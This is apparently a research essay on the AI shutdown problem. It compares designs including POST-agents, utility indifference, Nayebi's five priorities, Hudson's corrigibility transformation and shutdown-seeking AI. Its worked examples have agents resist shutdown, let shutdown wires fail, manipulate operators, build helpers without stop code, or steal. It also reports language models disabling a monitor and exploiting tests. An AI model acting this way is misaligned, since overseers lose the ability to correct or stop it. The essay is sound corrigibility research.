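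The second condition means that the agent won't give up utility to change the chance of a press. The proof replaces the button with a war between Northland and Southland, since the argument works for any event to which an agent should be indifferent. The agent sends a courier to one of the countries with a bet on who will win. The courier is a pacifist who usually persuades the local king to surrender, so the country the courier visits has only a 10 per cent chance of winning. The courier also charges 0.1 to carry a bet against that country.

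| Courier goes to | Bet on | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

Suppose the agent plans to send the courier to Northland and bet on Northland. Northland will then probably surrender, so sane betting makes the agent switch its bet to Southland. Weak indifference then makes it send the courier to Southland instead, which saves the fee whoever wins. Southland will then probably surrender, so sane betting makes the agent switch its bet to Northland. To save the fee, weak indifference then makes it return to the original plan of sending the courier to Northland. The agent prefers each plan to the one before, so its preferences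 form a cycle.

The post shows how to construct such a case for any utility function that ranks at least two outcomes differently. A design must therefore violate one of the conditions in some situations or accept circular preferences. A utility-indifferent agent violates sane betting. It would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if the button stays up and destroys a million if the button is pressed, even when a press is almost certain. An agent with preferential gaps, which has no preference between some of its options, violates weak indifference instead.

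Losing some bets may be acceptable, and the post suggests looking for designs that break one of the conditions in limited and predictable ways. A commenter went further and argued that a correctable agent *should* break the sane-betting condition. Suppose an AI's normal goal is to make people more intelligent, the sooner the better. It could run careful studies and cooperate with people throughout, or it could release a virus that raises intelligence faster and also rewrites people's values so that they never want to shut the AI down. If the chance of a button press is close to zero and exactly equal for both plans, sane betting favours the virus.

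The commenter proposed forcing the button's state, much as Taylor had. But this doesn't obviously rule out the virus. With the button forced off, the virus would still raise intelligence sooner, and with the button forced on, the agent would still shut down as instructed. The agent has no reason to reject the virus unless U_S penalises what it does to people's values.

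## Agents with no preference about when they are shut down

Most of the designs so far either have the agent rank shutting down against carrying on or adjust the payoffs until the two are equal. Another approach is to build an agent that doesn't compare them.

A shopper who is indifferent between two identical mugs will prefer one if it becomes £1 cheaper. The same shopper may have no preference between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea, and still have none after the mountain week becomes £1 cheaper. A lack of preference that survives a small improvement to one option is called a preferential gap. The gap here is only between the mountains and the sea, since the shopper prefers the cheaper mountain week to the same week at full price.

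### Why the wanted behaviour requires a gap

Wentworth argues in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* that we want an agent to be useful, so it should try to lay 110 bricks rather than 100 if nobody presses its shutdown button, and safe, so it shouldn't try to cause or prevent a shutdown. If the agent were indifferent between shutting down and laying 100 bricks, and also between shutting down and laying 110, it would have to be indifferent between 100 bricks and 110, and it wouldn't bother to lay the extra ten. It must therefore have a preferential gap, which means it has no preference between shutting down and laying either number of bricks, but isn't indifferent either.

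An expected-utility maximiser assigns a number to every outcome, so its preferences can't have gaps. Utility indifference works around this only by changing the number for shutdown whenever the agent's prospects change.

Thornley states the difficulty precisely in three theorems. The First Theorem covers an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and try to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press. The Second Theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Under the Third Theorem, an agent patient enough to be useful will accept losses early on to influence a later press, and more patient agents will accept larger losses.

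An agent that reliably leaves its shutdown button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley proposes giving up completeness, the condition that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

Thorstad doubts that the First Theorem covers the most dangerous cases, because the theorem leaves out what the agent learns when people ask it to stop. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing could do harm, and the agent may also dislike defying the request. In the same way, a dog that would like to eat something off the pavement may still drop it when told to. Thorstad's point seems right for agents that care about what people want, but Thornley's proposal is meant for cases where training has failed to produce such an agent.

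### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a course of events that ends in shutdown, and its length is the time until then. A POST-agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, it might prefer making five paperclips in a day to four, but have no preference between making five in a day and fifty in a week. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent with no preference between two trajectories picks between them at random.

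An agent with no preference about when it is shut down does not necessarily resist shutdown at random. Thornley argues that, outside a toy model, a competent agent never gives any length of time before shutdown a probability of exactly zero, so resisting and allowing shutdown lead to the same possible lengths with different probabilities. Thornley then assumes that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them, just as someone who is happy to let a wheel choose their ice cream has no reason to bribe the server to bias the wheel. Thornley proves from these conditions that the agent never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another, a property called Neutrality.

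Thornley illustrates this with a paperclip maker that can give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if shutdown is early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is later | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of time it could run before shutdown, finds that allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in both cases, and allows it.

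Neutrality doesn't settle cases where one option is better for a short trajectory and the other for a long one, as with most investments. For these, Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. The agent chooses option X over option Y if

Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l)

where X_l is what X offers if shutdown comes at length l, u_l is the agent's utility function for that length, and the sum runs over all possible lengths. An ordinary maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length under the option. Neutrality+ leaves those probabilities out. If the agent can earn $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later, the sums are 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests.

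Designers can scale the utility functions so that the agent plans as if early shutdown were, for example, half as likely as late shutdown. But the agent's actions never change those weights. Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do affects their chance of dying at any moment. That person would still save for next year but wouldn't spend anything on trying to live longer.

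### Whether the agent repairs its button

Suppose the wire to the shutdown button has corroded. The agent's project will be worth 10 by noon and 100 by evening, and repairing the wire would take time worth 1.

| | Repair the wire | Leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a shutdown signal arrives at noon | 20% | 1% |
| Utility if the signal arrives at noon | 9 | 10 |
| Utility if no signal arrives | 99 | 100 |
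| Sum under Neutrality+ | 108 | 110 |

The agent leaves the wire alone, even if the repair would use up only 0.001. Rescaling the utility functions wouldn't help, because repairing is worse in both cases. The agent also has no reason to cut a working wire, since that would take time too. If the repair used up nothing, the sums would be equal and the agent would choose at random. So a preferential gap about shutdown, like utility indifference, removes the agent's motive to attack the button but gives it no motive to maintain it.

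This result depends on what counts as shutdown. Thornley suggests defining it as the agent receiving a specific signal, with "never received" as one of the possible trajectory lengths. If designers instead measured length up to the button press, an agent with a broken wire could keep adding to its score after the press. It would then score higher at the same length, so it would have a reason to break the wire. Measuring up to the signal's arrival removes that reason, but it also makes a broken wire one more cause of a longer trajectory, and the agent has no preference about trajectory length.

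Neutral agents try to avoid other kinds of incapacitation. In Thornley's example, a rubbish-collecting robot waits for a clear road, because being hit by a car would lower its utility without changing when the shutdown signal arrives. The same motive can give an agent a reason to repair its button. Suppose people who find the button dead will cut the power at noon instead. If the agent leaves the wire corroded, 19 of the 99 per cent of cases without a signal now end in a power cut, and the average utility in those 99 per cent falls from 100 to about 83. Leaving the wire is then worth 10 + 83 = 93 and repairing it is worth 108, so the agent repairs it. But if it could guard the power supply by giving up 0.5, it would do that instead, because that would be worth 9.5 + 99.5 = 109. Taylor's agent had the same kind of motive to stop people from using bombs when the button failed.

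### Successors and stop code

Whether the agent makes its cranes stoppable depends on what its same-length preferences take into account. Suppose the project is worth 60 if the signal arrives early and 100 if it never arrives, and writing stop code for the cranes lowers both values by 0.1.

| What the agent's preferences count | Sum if it leaves the code out | Sum if it writes the code |
|---|---|---|
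| Only work done before the signal | 160 | 159.8 |
| Also 30 for work the cranes do after the signal | 190 | 159.8 |
| Work before the signal, minus 1000 if the cranes keep moving after it | −840 | 159.8 |

Thornley's example trajectories end at shutdown, as in the top row, where the agent leaves out the code to avoid losing 0.1. In the middle row, the agent would leave out the code even if writing it involved no loss. Only the agent in the bottom row writes the code. POST permits all three sets of preferences, so designers would have to train the agent to have those in the bottom row.

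In a footnote, Thornley claims an advantage here over the designs of Armstrong and Holtman, whose agents have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to shutdown commands. The bottom row partly supports his claim, because Neutrality+ gives early shutdown a fixed weight and no adjustment term cancels the loss of 1000. But this protects only what happens after the signal arrives, and the agent still won't give anything up to make sure the signal arrives.

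Thornley considers an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley calls this accidental resistance and recommends having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. This helps less when one change, such as a move to new hardware, disconnects them all. Somebody also still has to maintain them.

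Thornley also considers agents that build other agents. An AI can easily copy itself, and the copies will be neutral too. Making a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably require a training process, which people could watch for, and the original agent would itself struggle to make the new one do what it wants. These are good reasons to expect copies to keep the same attitude to shutdown. But they don't ensure that anyone connects the copies to a shutdown button, and they don't cover ordinary software such as a crane controller, which an agent can write without training anything.

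The main agent can also treat the stopping of one helper machine as incapacitation. Stopping a helper reduces the work done without changing when the main agent's own shutdown signal arrives, so the agent has a reason to prevent it, the same reason the robot has for avoiding cars. Designers would need to define shutdown so that it covers the helpers too.

### Training agents to choose lengths at random

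Unlike most proposals for the shutdown problem, POST comes with a training method that researchers have tried. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to collect coins in small grids. A run ends after a set number of moves unless the agent steps on a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times in a row, and on run i, a coin of value c earns a reward of

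λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where N is how often the agent has already chosen this length in the series, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most it could collect at this length, and λ is 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one on its first two runs. On the third run, the reward is multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the long one again and by about 1.11 if it chooses the short one. The agent can't tell the runs apart, so it can't simply alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length equally often, at random, and collect as much as possible at whichever length comes up.

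Neutrality ranged from 0 bits for an agent that always chose the same length to 1 bit for an agent that split evenly between two. Usefulness was the average share of the available coins, by value, that the agent collected at its chosen length. In the main example, agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness, while agents trained with the new reward scored 0.99 and 0.90. The new reward formula divides by m. Designers won't know m exactly for complicated tasks, but a rough figure may be enough. In another grid, when the reward left out that division, neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one length offered ten times as much as the other.

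In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended this to neural networks and to grids that the agents hadn't seen in training. Their agents were 11 or 18 per cent more useful on the new grids than ordinary agents, depending on the training algorithm. The researchers think that random choices may have kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training prompts describe a task, such as writing a policy memo, and offer a better and a worse result for each of two shutdown times. After training, both models split almost evenly between the two times and almost always chose the better result. The researchers then tested whether the models would accept worse results to influence when they are shut down. In one prompt, a speech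 scores 4 if shutdown is early and 9 if it is late. The model can lower both scores by one point to cut the chance of early shutdown from 60 to 30 per cent, which raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Share of prompts where paying is the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

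The models had trained only on choices between fixed shutdown times, so their training generalised to a new kind of choice. But a 30 per cent chance of accepting a lower score to influence shutdown is still far from Neutrality, which requires the agent never to do so. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so left its score at each length unchanged or even improved it, which suggests that it had partly learned to leave shutdown times alone in general.

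In every prompt in the main test, the model could choose to delay shutdown. A similar prompt could let the model give up a point of score to repair a shutdown button. A model that had fully learned Neutrality would refuse, by the same calculation as for the corroded wire.

### Whether the gaps last

Gaps in an agent's preferences may turn into preferences when it makes a series of choices. Suppose an agent prefers laying 110 bricks to laying 100, but has no preference between either and being shut down. It could commit in advance to causing the shutdown button to be pressed in some cases where it would lay 100 bricks, and to preventing a press in equally many cases where it could lay 110. The overall chance of a press stays the same, but the agent lays 110 bricks in a larger share of the cases where the button isn't pressed. The agent prefers this arrangement, although people no longer control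 when it shuts down. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* calls this trammelling, a term it takes from work by Sami Petersen.

In the discussion under the post, Thornley replies that interfering with the button uses resources, so the agent already prefers to leave it alone. Trammelling can turn a gap into a preference, but it can't reverse a preference the agent already has. Petersen adds that some gaps will always remain. Another reader objects that interference may use no resources that matter to the agent at the time. The agent might be idle, or might find it easier to invent data for its operators than to collect it. The reader also points out that a button may need maintenance, and that letting it fail could take fewer resources than defending it. Thornley's reply doesn't address this case, because a button that needs maintenance will fail if the agent leaves it alone.

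Thornley concedes that Neutrality+ leaves a related problem, the "managing the news" that led Soares and colleagues' agent to build a mechanical arm. In Thornley's example, an agent has earned $2, and a coin toss decides whether its last step will earn $3 or nothing. If the $3 is on offer, people will probably shut the agent down before it can earn it. The agent can build a robot beforehand that resists shutdown only when the $3 is on offer. The robot raises the agent's average total, in the cases where it reaches the last step, from $2.50 to $3.33. If the agent gives equal weight to reaching the last step and being shut down before it, it will pay up to about 42 cents for the robot. Thornley replies that such schemes usually cost the agent more than they gain it, and that the cheapest ones will tend to be obvious, so people can notice them and shut the agent down. Thornley responds in much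 the same way to the worry that a neutral agent might rewrite its own preferences.

### What neutrality costs in performance

Thorstad argues that POST can reduce an agent's performance without limit. If pressing a button in one of the grids gives the agent time to collect a thousand more coins, a fully neutral agent still presses it only half the time. Thorstad compares this to a tax dodger who reasons that not paying is better whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that paying makes jail less likely.

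Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect a parked car. The owner would rather keep the $10 whether or not the windscreen is smashed, but paying still makes sense because it makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley points out that this depends on the owner preferring to pay and have an intact windscreen over not paying and having a smashed one. A POST-agent has no such preference between trajectories of different lengths, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standard, but its users may still lose a great deal. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if nobody shuts it down afterwards. Stealing raises the chance of shutdown from 1 to 99 per cent, so working is worth $100 on average and stealing about $3. A neutral agent steals, because stealing earns a dollar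 more whether or not the agent is shut down.

Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down, train it to dislike stealing, and do the same for each other fault they find. Training would have to produce POST on the first attempt, but people could correct everything else later. This works only if the shutdown signal keeps reaching the agent through every round of correction, and a neutral agent won't spend resources maintaining the wire that carries it.

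## Rewarding the agent for keeping the measure

A neutral agent won't spend resources to repair its shutdown wire, because its goal gives the wire no value. Designers could add that value directly by writing a reward for a working button, or a penalty for a broken one, into the agent's utility function. The reward or penalty would have to be large enough to outweigh the resources used for upkeep, and designers would have to decide exactly what earns the reward.

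### A working button or a pressed one

Suppose an agent's project is worth 100 if it runs to the end and nothing if people shut the agent down. The wire to the shutdown button has broken, and repairing it would reduce the agent's total by 1. If the button works, there is a 10 per cent chance that people will press it. The first agent in the table gets an extra 20 if the button works. The second gets 120 if someone presses it. The third gets the extra 20 if the button works, plus the compensation used in utility indifference, so a press doesn't change its total.

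| What the agent gets | Leaves the wire | Repairs it | Repairs it and influences the operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 for a working button | 100 | 109.1 | 118, if it persuades them not to press |
| 120 for a press | 100 | 101.1 | 120, if it alarms them into pressing |
| 20 for a working button, with compensation for a press | 100 | 119 | 118, if it persuades them not to press |

The first agent keeps the shutdown button working but talks people out of pressing it, because a press would still end its project. The second agent's reward for shutdown is too high, so it repairs the button's wire and then frightens the operators into pressing the button. The third repairs the wire and doesn't try to influence whether the operators press the button.

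The reward works only if it is part of U_N, the goal the agent pursues before a press. If designers put it in U_S, the adjustment term cancels it, just as it cancelled the penalty for moving cranes. The third agent will still make the bad bets that come with utility indifference, but it shows that an agent can value having a button without valuing a press.

### Nayebi's five priorities

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, puts safety ahead of the agent's task. An assistant scores its behaviour on five terms, in order of importance:

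1. Deference: it waits for a person's approval before acting.
2. Switch access: it leaves the chance that the off-switch works unchanged.
3. Truthfulness: everything it tells people is true.
4. Caution: it leaves a range of other objectives as achievable as they were before.
5. Task: it does its ordinary job well.

An agent with a strict priority order compares its options on the first term and uses the next one only to break ties. This would fully answer the cost argument, because no saving on the task could outweigh a loss on a higher term.

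Nayebi approximates such an order with weights. The assistant multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The task score has a fixed maximum and minimum. Suppose it runs from −1 to 1 and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, which satisfy Nayebi's conditions in the simplest case. Wrecking a working switch then lowers the total by 5, while doing the task as well as possible rather than as badly as possible raises it by only 2.

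The agent can still accept smaller losses. Lowering the chance that the switch works from 90 to 80 per cent loses only 0.5, so a gain of 0.6 on the task outweighs it. Nayebi prevents this for the caution term by tying its weight to the smallest loss that can occur. If that loss is 0.01, caution must have more than 200 times the weight of the task. The switch term has no such condition because the proof doesn't need one.

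In Nayebi's one-round game, the assistant can propose an act and wait for a person's answer, turn itself off, or act at once, which also disables the switch. Waiting scores 1 for deference and the other two moves score −1, so the best policy always waits. Waiting never disables the switch, so the first term, deference, is enough on its own to protect it. Like Soares and colleagues' three-step model, the game has no wire that can wear out.

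If the switch could wear out, the second term would often discourage the assistant from maintaining it. The formula uses the absolute difference between two probabilities that the switch works, so the assistant loses as many points for raising the probability as for lowering it by the same amount. The 2025 version measures the difference from the present probability, while the workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026) measures it from what the probability would be if the assistant did nothing.

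| What the assistant does | Score in the 2025 version | Score in the 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Lets a wire corrode, so that the switch's chance of working falls from 90% to 60% | −0.3 | 0 |
| Maintains that wire, so that the chance stays at 90% | 0 | −0.3 |
| Leaves a broken switch at 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Repairs it, raising the chance to 90% | −0.7 | −0.7 |

Under these formulas, the earlier assistant has a reason to maintain a switch but not to repair one, and the later assistant has no reason to do either. Nayebi meant the term to preserve access to the switch, not to maximise it, and this keeps the assistant from continually adding protections. People can still repair the switch themselves, but an agent that leaves a broken switch alone isn't fully corrigible. Nayebi works from Soares and colleagues' five desiderata, which don't include repair.

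Nayebi covers successors in a game with many rounds, where the assistant can create new agents. The theorem assumes that every new agent inherits all five terms. Designers might be able to enforce this in software, and the 2026 version also penalises changes to the assistant's own terms. But the theorem doesn't show that an assistant would choose to build agents like itself. It is also hard to see how the theorem would apply to a crane controller, which has no utility function to copy the terms into.

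The result for many rounds also requires each safety margin to exceed anything the assistant could gain or lose in later rounds. Nayebi says that raising the weights can achieve this only if the assistant values each round less than a third as much as the one before, and that designers must otherwise limit the size of the rewards. But the first three weights must all exceed the fourth, and with them included, the conditions seem to require a factor below a tenth.

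If the learned terms and the planning contain no errors, the assistant never acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. Errors weaken this guarantee quickly. At a factor of a third, the bound on the chance of failure over ten rounds is about 29,500 times the bound for one round.

Nayebi also proves that no program can always tell whether an arbitrary agent, such as one that hackers have altered, will ever break the rules. For any computer program, one could build an agent that behaves well unless that program stops, and then misbehaves. A perfect checker could then tell whether any given program stops, but this is the halting problem, which no general method can solve. This doesn't prevent people from proving that a particular design is safe, but an agent that wanted all its successors to be stoppable would have to stick to designs it could analyse.

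Checking an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible. Nayebi's test uses noisy simulations and passes the agent if the estimated violation rate is below 25%. As described, the test would usually pass an agent that breaks the rules in 10% of runs.

### Hudson's transformed goals

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, turns almost any goal into one that accepts updates, including shutdown. In Hudson's example, an agent has to cross a grid to reach a target, and one tile on the way may trigger a request to shut down. A button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. An ordinary agent walks straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If designers forbid it to refuse, it detours to the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it goes back to the tile to trigger a request.

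The transformation has three parts. First, the agent can refuse any update without loss, so it no longer has a reason to use resources to prevent one. Second, the agent cares only about the immediate reward for each action, which is the long-run value the action would have under the original goal *if the agent refused updates*. It receives this reward even when it accepts them. Third, the agent gets a small bonus, δ, for accepting an update.

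Suppose the direct route is worth 10 to an agent that refuses to shut down, the detour is worth 9, the tile triggers a shutdown request 90 per cent of the time, and δ is 0.5.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refusing shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accepting shutdown | 1 | 10.5 |
| Detour, refusing shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accepting shutdown | 9 | 9.5 |

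The transformed agent takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept shutdown, whether or not a request arrives, so it has no reason to trigger a request.

This method rewards the agent for staying open to correction, but not for maintaining the channel that carries updates. The agent values each action as if it would refuse every update, so it loses nothing when the channel breaks. If repairing the channel lowered the agent's score on the direct route by 0.1, it would score 10.4 with the repair and 10.5 without it. Hudson also notes that the method doesn't discourage the agent from blocking updates when doing so leaves its score unchanged. Designers therefore have to make sure that disrupting the channel always lowers the agent's score at least slightly.

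Hudson's extension for new agents gives the original agent the power to refuse updates to everything it builds, which removes its reason to prefer agents that people can't correct. The original agent is also penalized for building any agent that isn't corrigible, and the penalty is larger than the difference in value between its best and worst options. On the building site, if every plan is worth between 0 and 100, a penalty of 101 reduces the value of leaving out the stop code from 100 to −1. The agent therefore writes the code if doing so lowers the plan's value by 0.1, as people would want, but it would also write the code if doing so lowered the value by 99.

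Hudson proves that the extended version passes corrigibility on to all later agents without reducing performance, as long as nobody requests an update. But the theorem measures performance by a goal that already includes the penalty, so it doesn't count what the agent gives up to avoid the penalty. The proof also assumes a known list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. Hudson leaves a full definition of these actions to later work and suggests that, for now, the list could consist of training neural networks on incorrigible goals, which would leave out the crane software.

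In one version of the grid, the transformed agents accepted shutdown in 92 per cent of 64 training runs, about as often as the tile requested it. Agents trained in four other ways accepted in fewer than 10 per cent, and those that couldn't refuse usually pressed the disabling button first. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models knew that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed a plan to do this. They could disable the monitor, and did so 73 per cent of the time. When their instructions described the transformed goal, this fell to 1 per cent, though they still tried to exploit the tests about as often. The models would then leave a working monitor alone, but the experiment didn't test whether they would repair a broken one.

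The protection covers only the channels that designers designate. In another version of the grid, a second tile can shut the agent down, and the intended behaviour is to disable that tile. This makes sense if the tile represents a hijacker. But if designers forgot to designate an emergency power cut, the agent would have the same reason to prevent it.

### Agents that want to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would make it useful by blocking its access to shutdown until it completed tasks for them. For example, they might lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down, which would alert people to the new ability before the AI used it for anything else. Conitzer discusses a similar proposal and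 asks when it would be a good idea.

An agent that seeks its own shutdown has a strong motive to repair a broken shutdown wire, but only if the wire is its best route to shutdown. It gains nothing from a working shutdown button on machines that keep running after it is off. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that an AI told to make paperclips before it can shut down might build helpers that don't seek shutdown. They reply that the AI would want a safe design because it would face the same risks as human designers, since a helper might learn the wrong goal. That gives the AI a reason to avoid helpers that might delay its own shutdown, but not helpers that would run out of control only after it has shut down.

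The main objection, raised by Soares and colleagues, is that an agent like this may manipulate or harm people to make them press the button. Goldstein and Robinson see this as a problem of designing the barriers well. Suppose an AI that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures so that people will turn it off. They do, then change the next version's surroundings so that misbehaviour no longer benefits it. For example, they could respond with a slow shutdown, cutting the AI's computing power until it can barely run but isn't off. Goldstein and Robinson think critics would have to show that effective barriers are impossible, and they doubt that this would be easy.

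The reply is convincing for disturbing pictures, because people can see a few and try again without much harm. It is weaker for an AI that can do serious damage on its first attempt. A slow shutdown also requires people to withhold the one thing that would end the harm immediately, and an AI that expects them to give in still has a reason to cause the harm.

Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development, to test whether the process is safe, and then deploying AIs with other goals. The deployed systems would then not try to get themselves switched off, but the automatic alarm would be lost, and the systems would need some other reason to maintain their buttons. Goldstein and Robinson concede that a shutdown-seeking AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, which would mean protecting one safety measure by opposing another.

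### What a penalty leaves out

Designers might instead add a penalty for each bad outcome, such as blocking the button or building a machine without a button. Soares and colleagues rejected this because an agent that still gains by deceiving its programmers will look for a way to influence them that the penalty doesn't define as deception. They consider a program that runs such a search dangerous even if people expect the search to fail. They compare the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread instead of redesigning the toaster.

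This objection is strongest against an agent that has a motive to avoid being stopped. An agent that is indifferent to a press, and is penalized only for missing stop code, has no such motive, but it will look for the easiest thing to write that counts as stop code. That might be a routine that halts the crane's motor and leaves the load swinging. The penalty still has to be defined carefully, but this is a much smaller problem than an agent searching for new ways to deceive people. It therefore seems better to remove the motive to resist first and only then add a reward for upkeep, as Holtman did, than to rely on penalties for both.

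A reward can also teach the agent to value the wrong thing. Goldstein and Robinson warn that an AI trained to press a shutdown button may come to value pressing it rather than the shutdown that follows. The AI would then have a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it.

Even a shutdown button that works perfectly may give people little control. Nayebi describes an overseer who approves everything the assistant proposes. Each approved act is worth −2 to people, while a shutdown would have been worth −1. The assistant waits for permission, tells the truth and leaves the button alone, yet people are still worse off than if they had shut it down. Truthfulness is only a partial safeguard because, as Nayebi points out, a true message can leave out crucial information.

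It would be better to base the reward on whether an informed person who decided to stop the agent could do so. That is harder to measure than whether a circuit is intact. Surprise drills would give some evidence, but an agent that could recognise a drill might prepare only for drills.

### How much the agent should pay

Goldstein and Robinson describe a general problem with agents that want to be sure of success. An AI that is 99.999 per cent confident it has made a thousand paperclips can still raise its confidence by counting them again or making more. They think shutdown-seeking AIs are unlikely to do this, because an AI that succeeds in shutting down can't go on checking. An agent that values a working shutdown button can keep checking the button, because succeeding doesn't turn the agent off.

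Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the button has a hidden fault, and that each inspection halves this chance but uses resources worth 1 to the agent. If a working button is worth 100, the first inspection gains 5, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. A fourth would gain only about 0.6, so the agent stops after three. If the button is worth 1,000,000, the agent stops after sixteen. If the button has strict priority over its ordinary task, the agent never stops, because another inspection always lowers the chance of a fault a little, and the task matters only when choosing between options that are equally good for the button. This is the agent Soares and colleagues had in mind when they warned against preserving shutdown "at all costs".

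In this example, multiplying the reward by ten thousand adds only thirteen inspections. Setting the reward too high becomes a more serious problem with the remote hazards and extortion threats that Holtman warned about.

The reward has to exceed the most that any one repair is likely to use up, since a single refusal can lose the measure. It should also stay below the point where people would rather lose the measure than have the agent use up so much to keep it. If people think there is a 1 per cent chance that they will need the button, and that not having it would then lose them 3,000, the button is worth 30 to them. If the largest repair uses up 5, any reward between 5 and 30 will do. This range is much easier to hit than the safe range for a fixed shutdown payoff, which shrinks as the agent becomes more capable.

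Few of the designs above aim for a range like this. Under Hudson's basic transformation, the agent will give up nothing to maintain the measure, and under the extension it values maintenance above anything else it could do. Nayebi's switch term already gives its highest score for leaving the switch alone, so the agent has no reason to check the switch endlessly, but it also gets no credit for repairing it. A shutdown-seeking agent will do whatever brings its own shutdown closer, so it may put far too much effort into maintaining its own button and none into maintaining any other agent's.

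The reward could be smaller if the agent may report a broken measure instead of repairing it, as Soares and colleagues' definition allows. A report takes about a minute even if the repair would take a month, and people can then decide whether the repair is worth it. Before the agent starts a new machine, it could also tell people that the machine has no stop function. The agent would still need enough of a reward to look for faults, because it can't report a broken wire that it hasn't checked.

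## Making human correction the agent's own aim

A reward for upkeep covers only what the designers thought to reward, so some researchers have looked for a broader aim that would lead an agent to maintain its safety measures without a separate reward for each. The agent might aim to serve wishes it has to learn from people, or to keep people able to correct it. With either aim, it would repair a shutdown wire because the repair, like its ordinary work, serves that aim.

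### The off switch as a source of information

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a robot that works for a person but isn't sure what the person wants. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. It doesn't know U, which could be positive or negative, but has a probability for each possible value. The robot scores every outcome by its value to the person, and it has three possible moves.

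| The robot's move | If the person lets it continue | If the person presses the off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once, bypassing the switch | U | U |
| Proposes the action and waits | U | 0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that U is 10 and a 20 per cent chance that it is −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits, a person who judges correctly will allow the action if U is 10 and stop it if U is −20, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot therefore waits, and a working switch is worth 8 − 4 = 4 to it.

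Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a person who always chooses correctly, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The person's choice shows the robot whether U is positive, and free information like this is worth having before any decision.

This works only because the person's choice depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off 20 per cent of the time, whatever U was, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. A robot that treats a press of the switch as a random event can at best be indifferent to it, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relate this case to the indifference results of Soares and colleagues.

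The game has no wire that can break, but the earlier formula for upkeep still applies. There is a 20 per cent chance that someone will need the switch, and it would then avert a loss of 20, so the robot will give up as much as 4 to keep it working. L is above zero because the robot counts harm to the person as its own loss. If a repair uses up 1, the robot ends with 7 instead of 4. Unlike a causally indifferent agent, the robot has a reason to repair the switch, clear the way to the button and keep the person well informed, since it learns less from a confused person's choice.

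### When there is little left to learn

The motive weakens as the robot becomes surer of what the person wants. In the table, the two possible values of U stay the same and only the chance that the action is harmful changes.

| Chance that the action is harmful | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Most the robot will give up for the switch | Error rate above which it bypasses the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
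| 20% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

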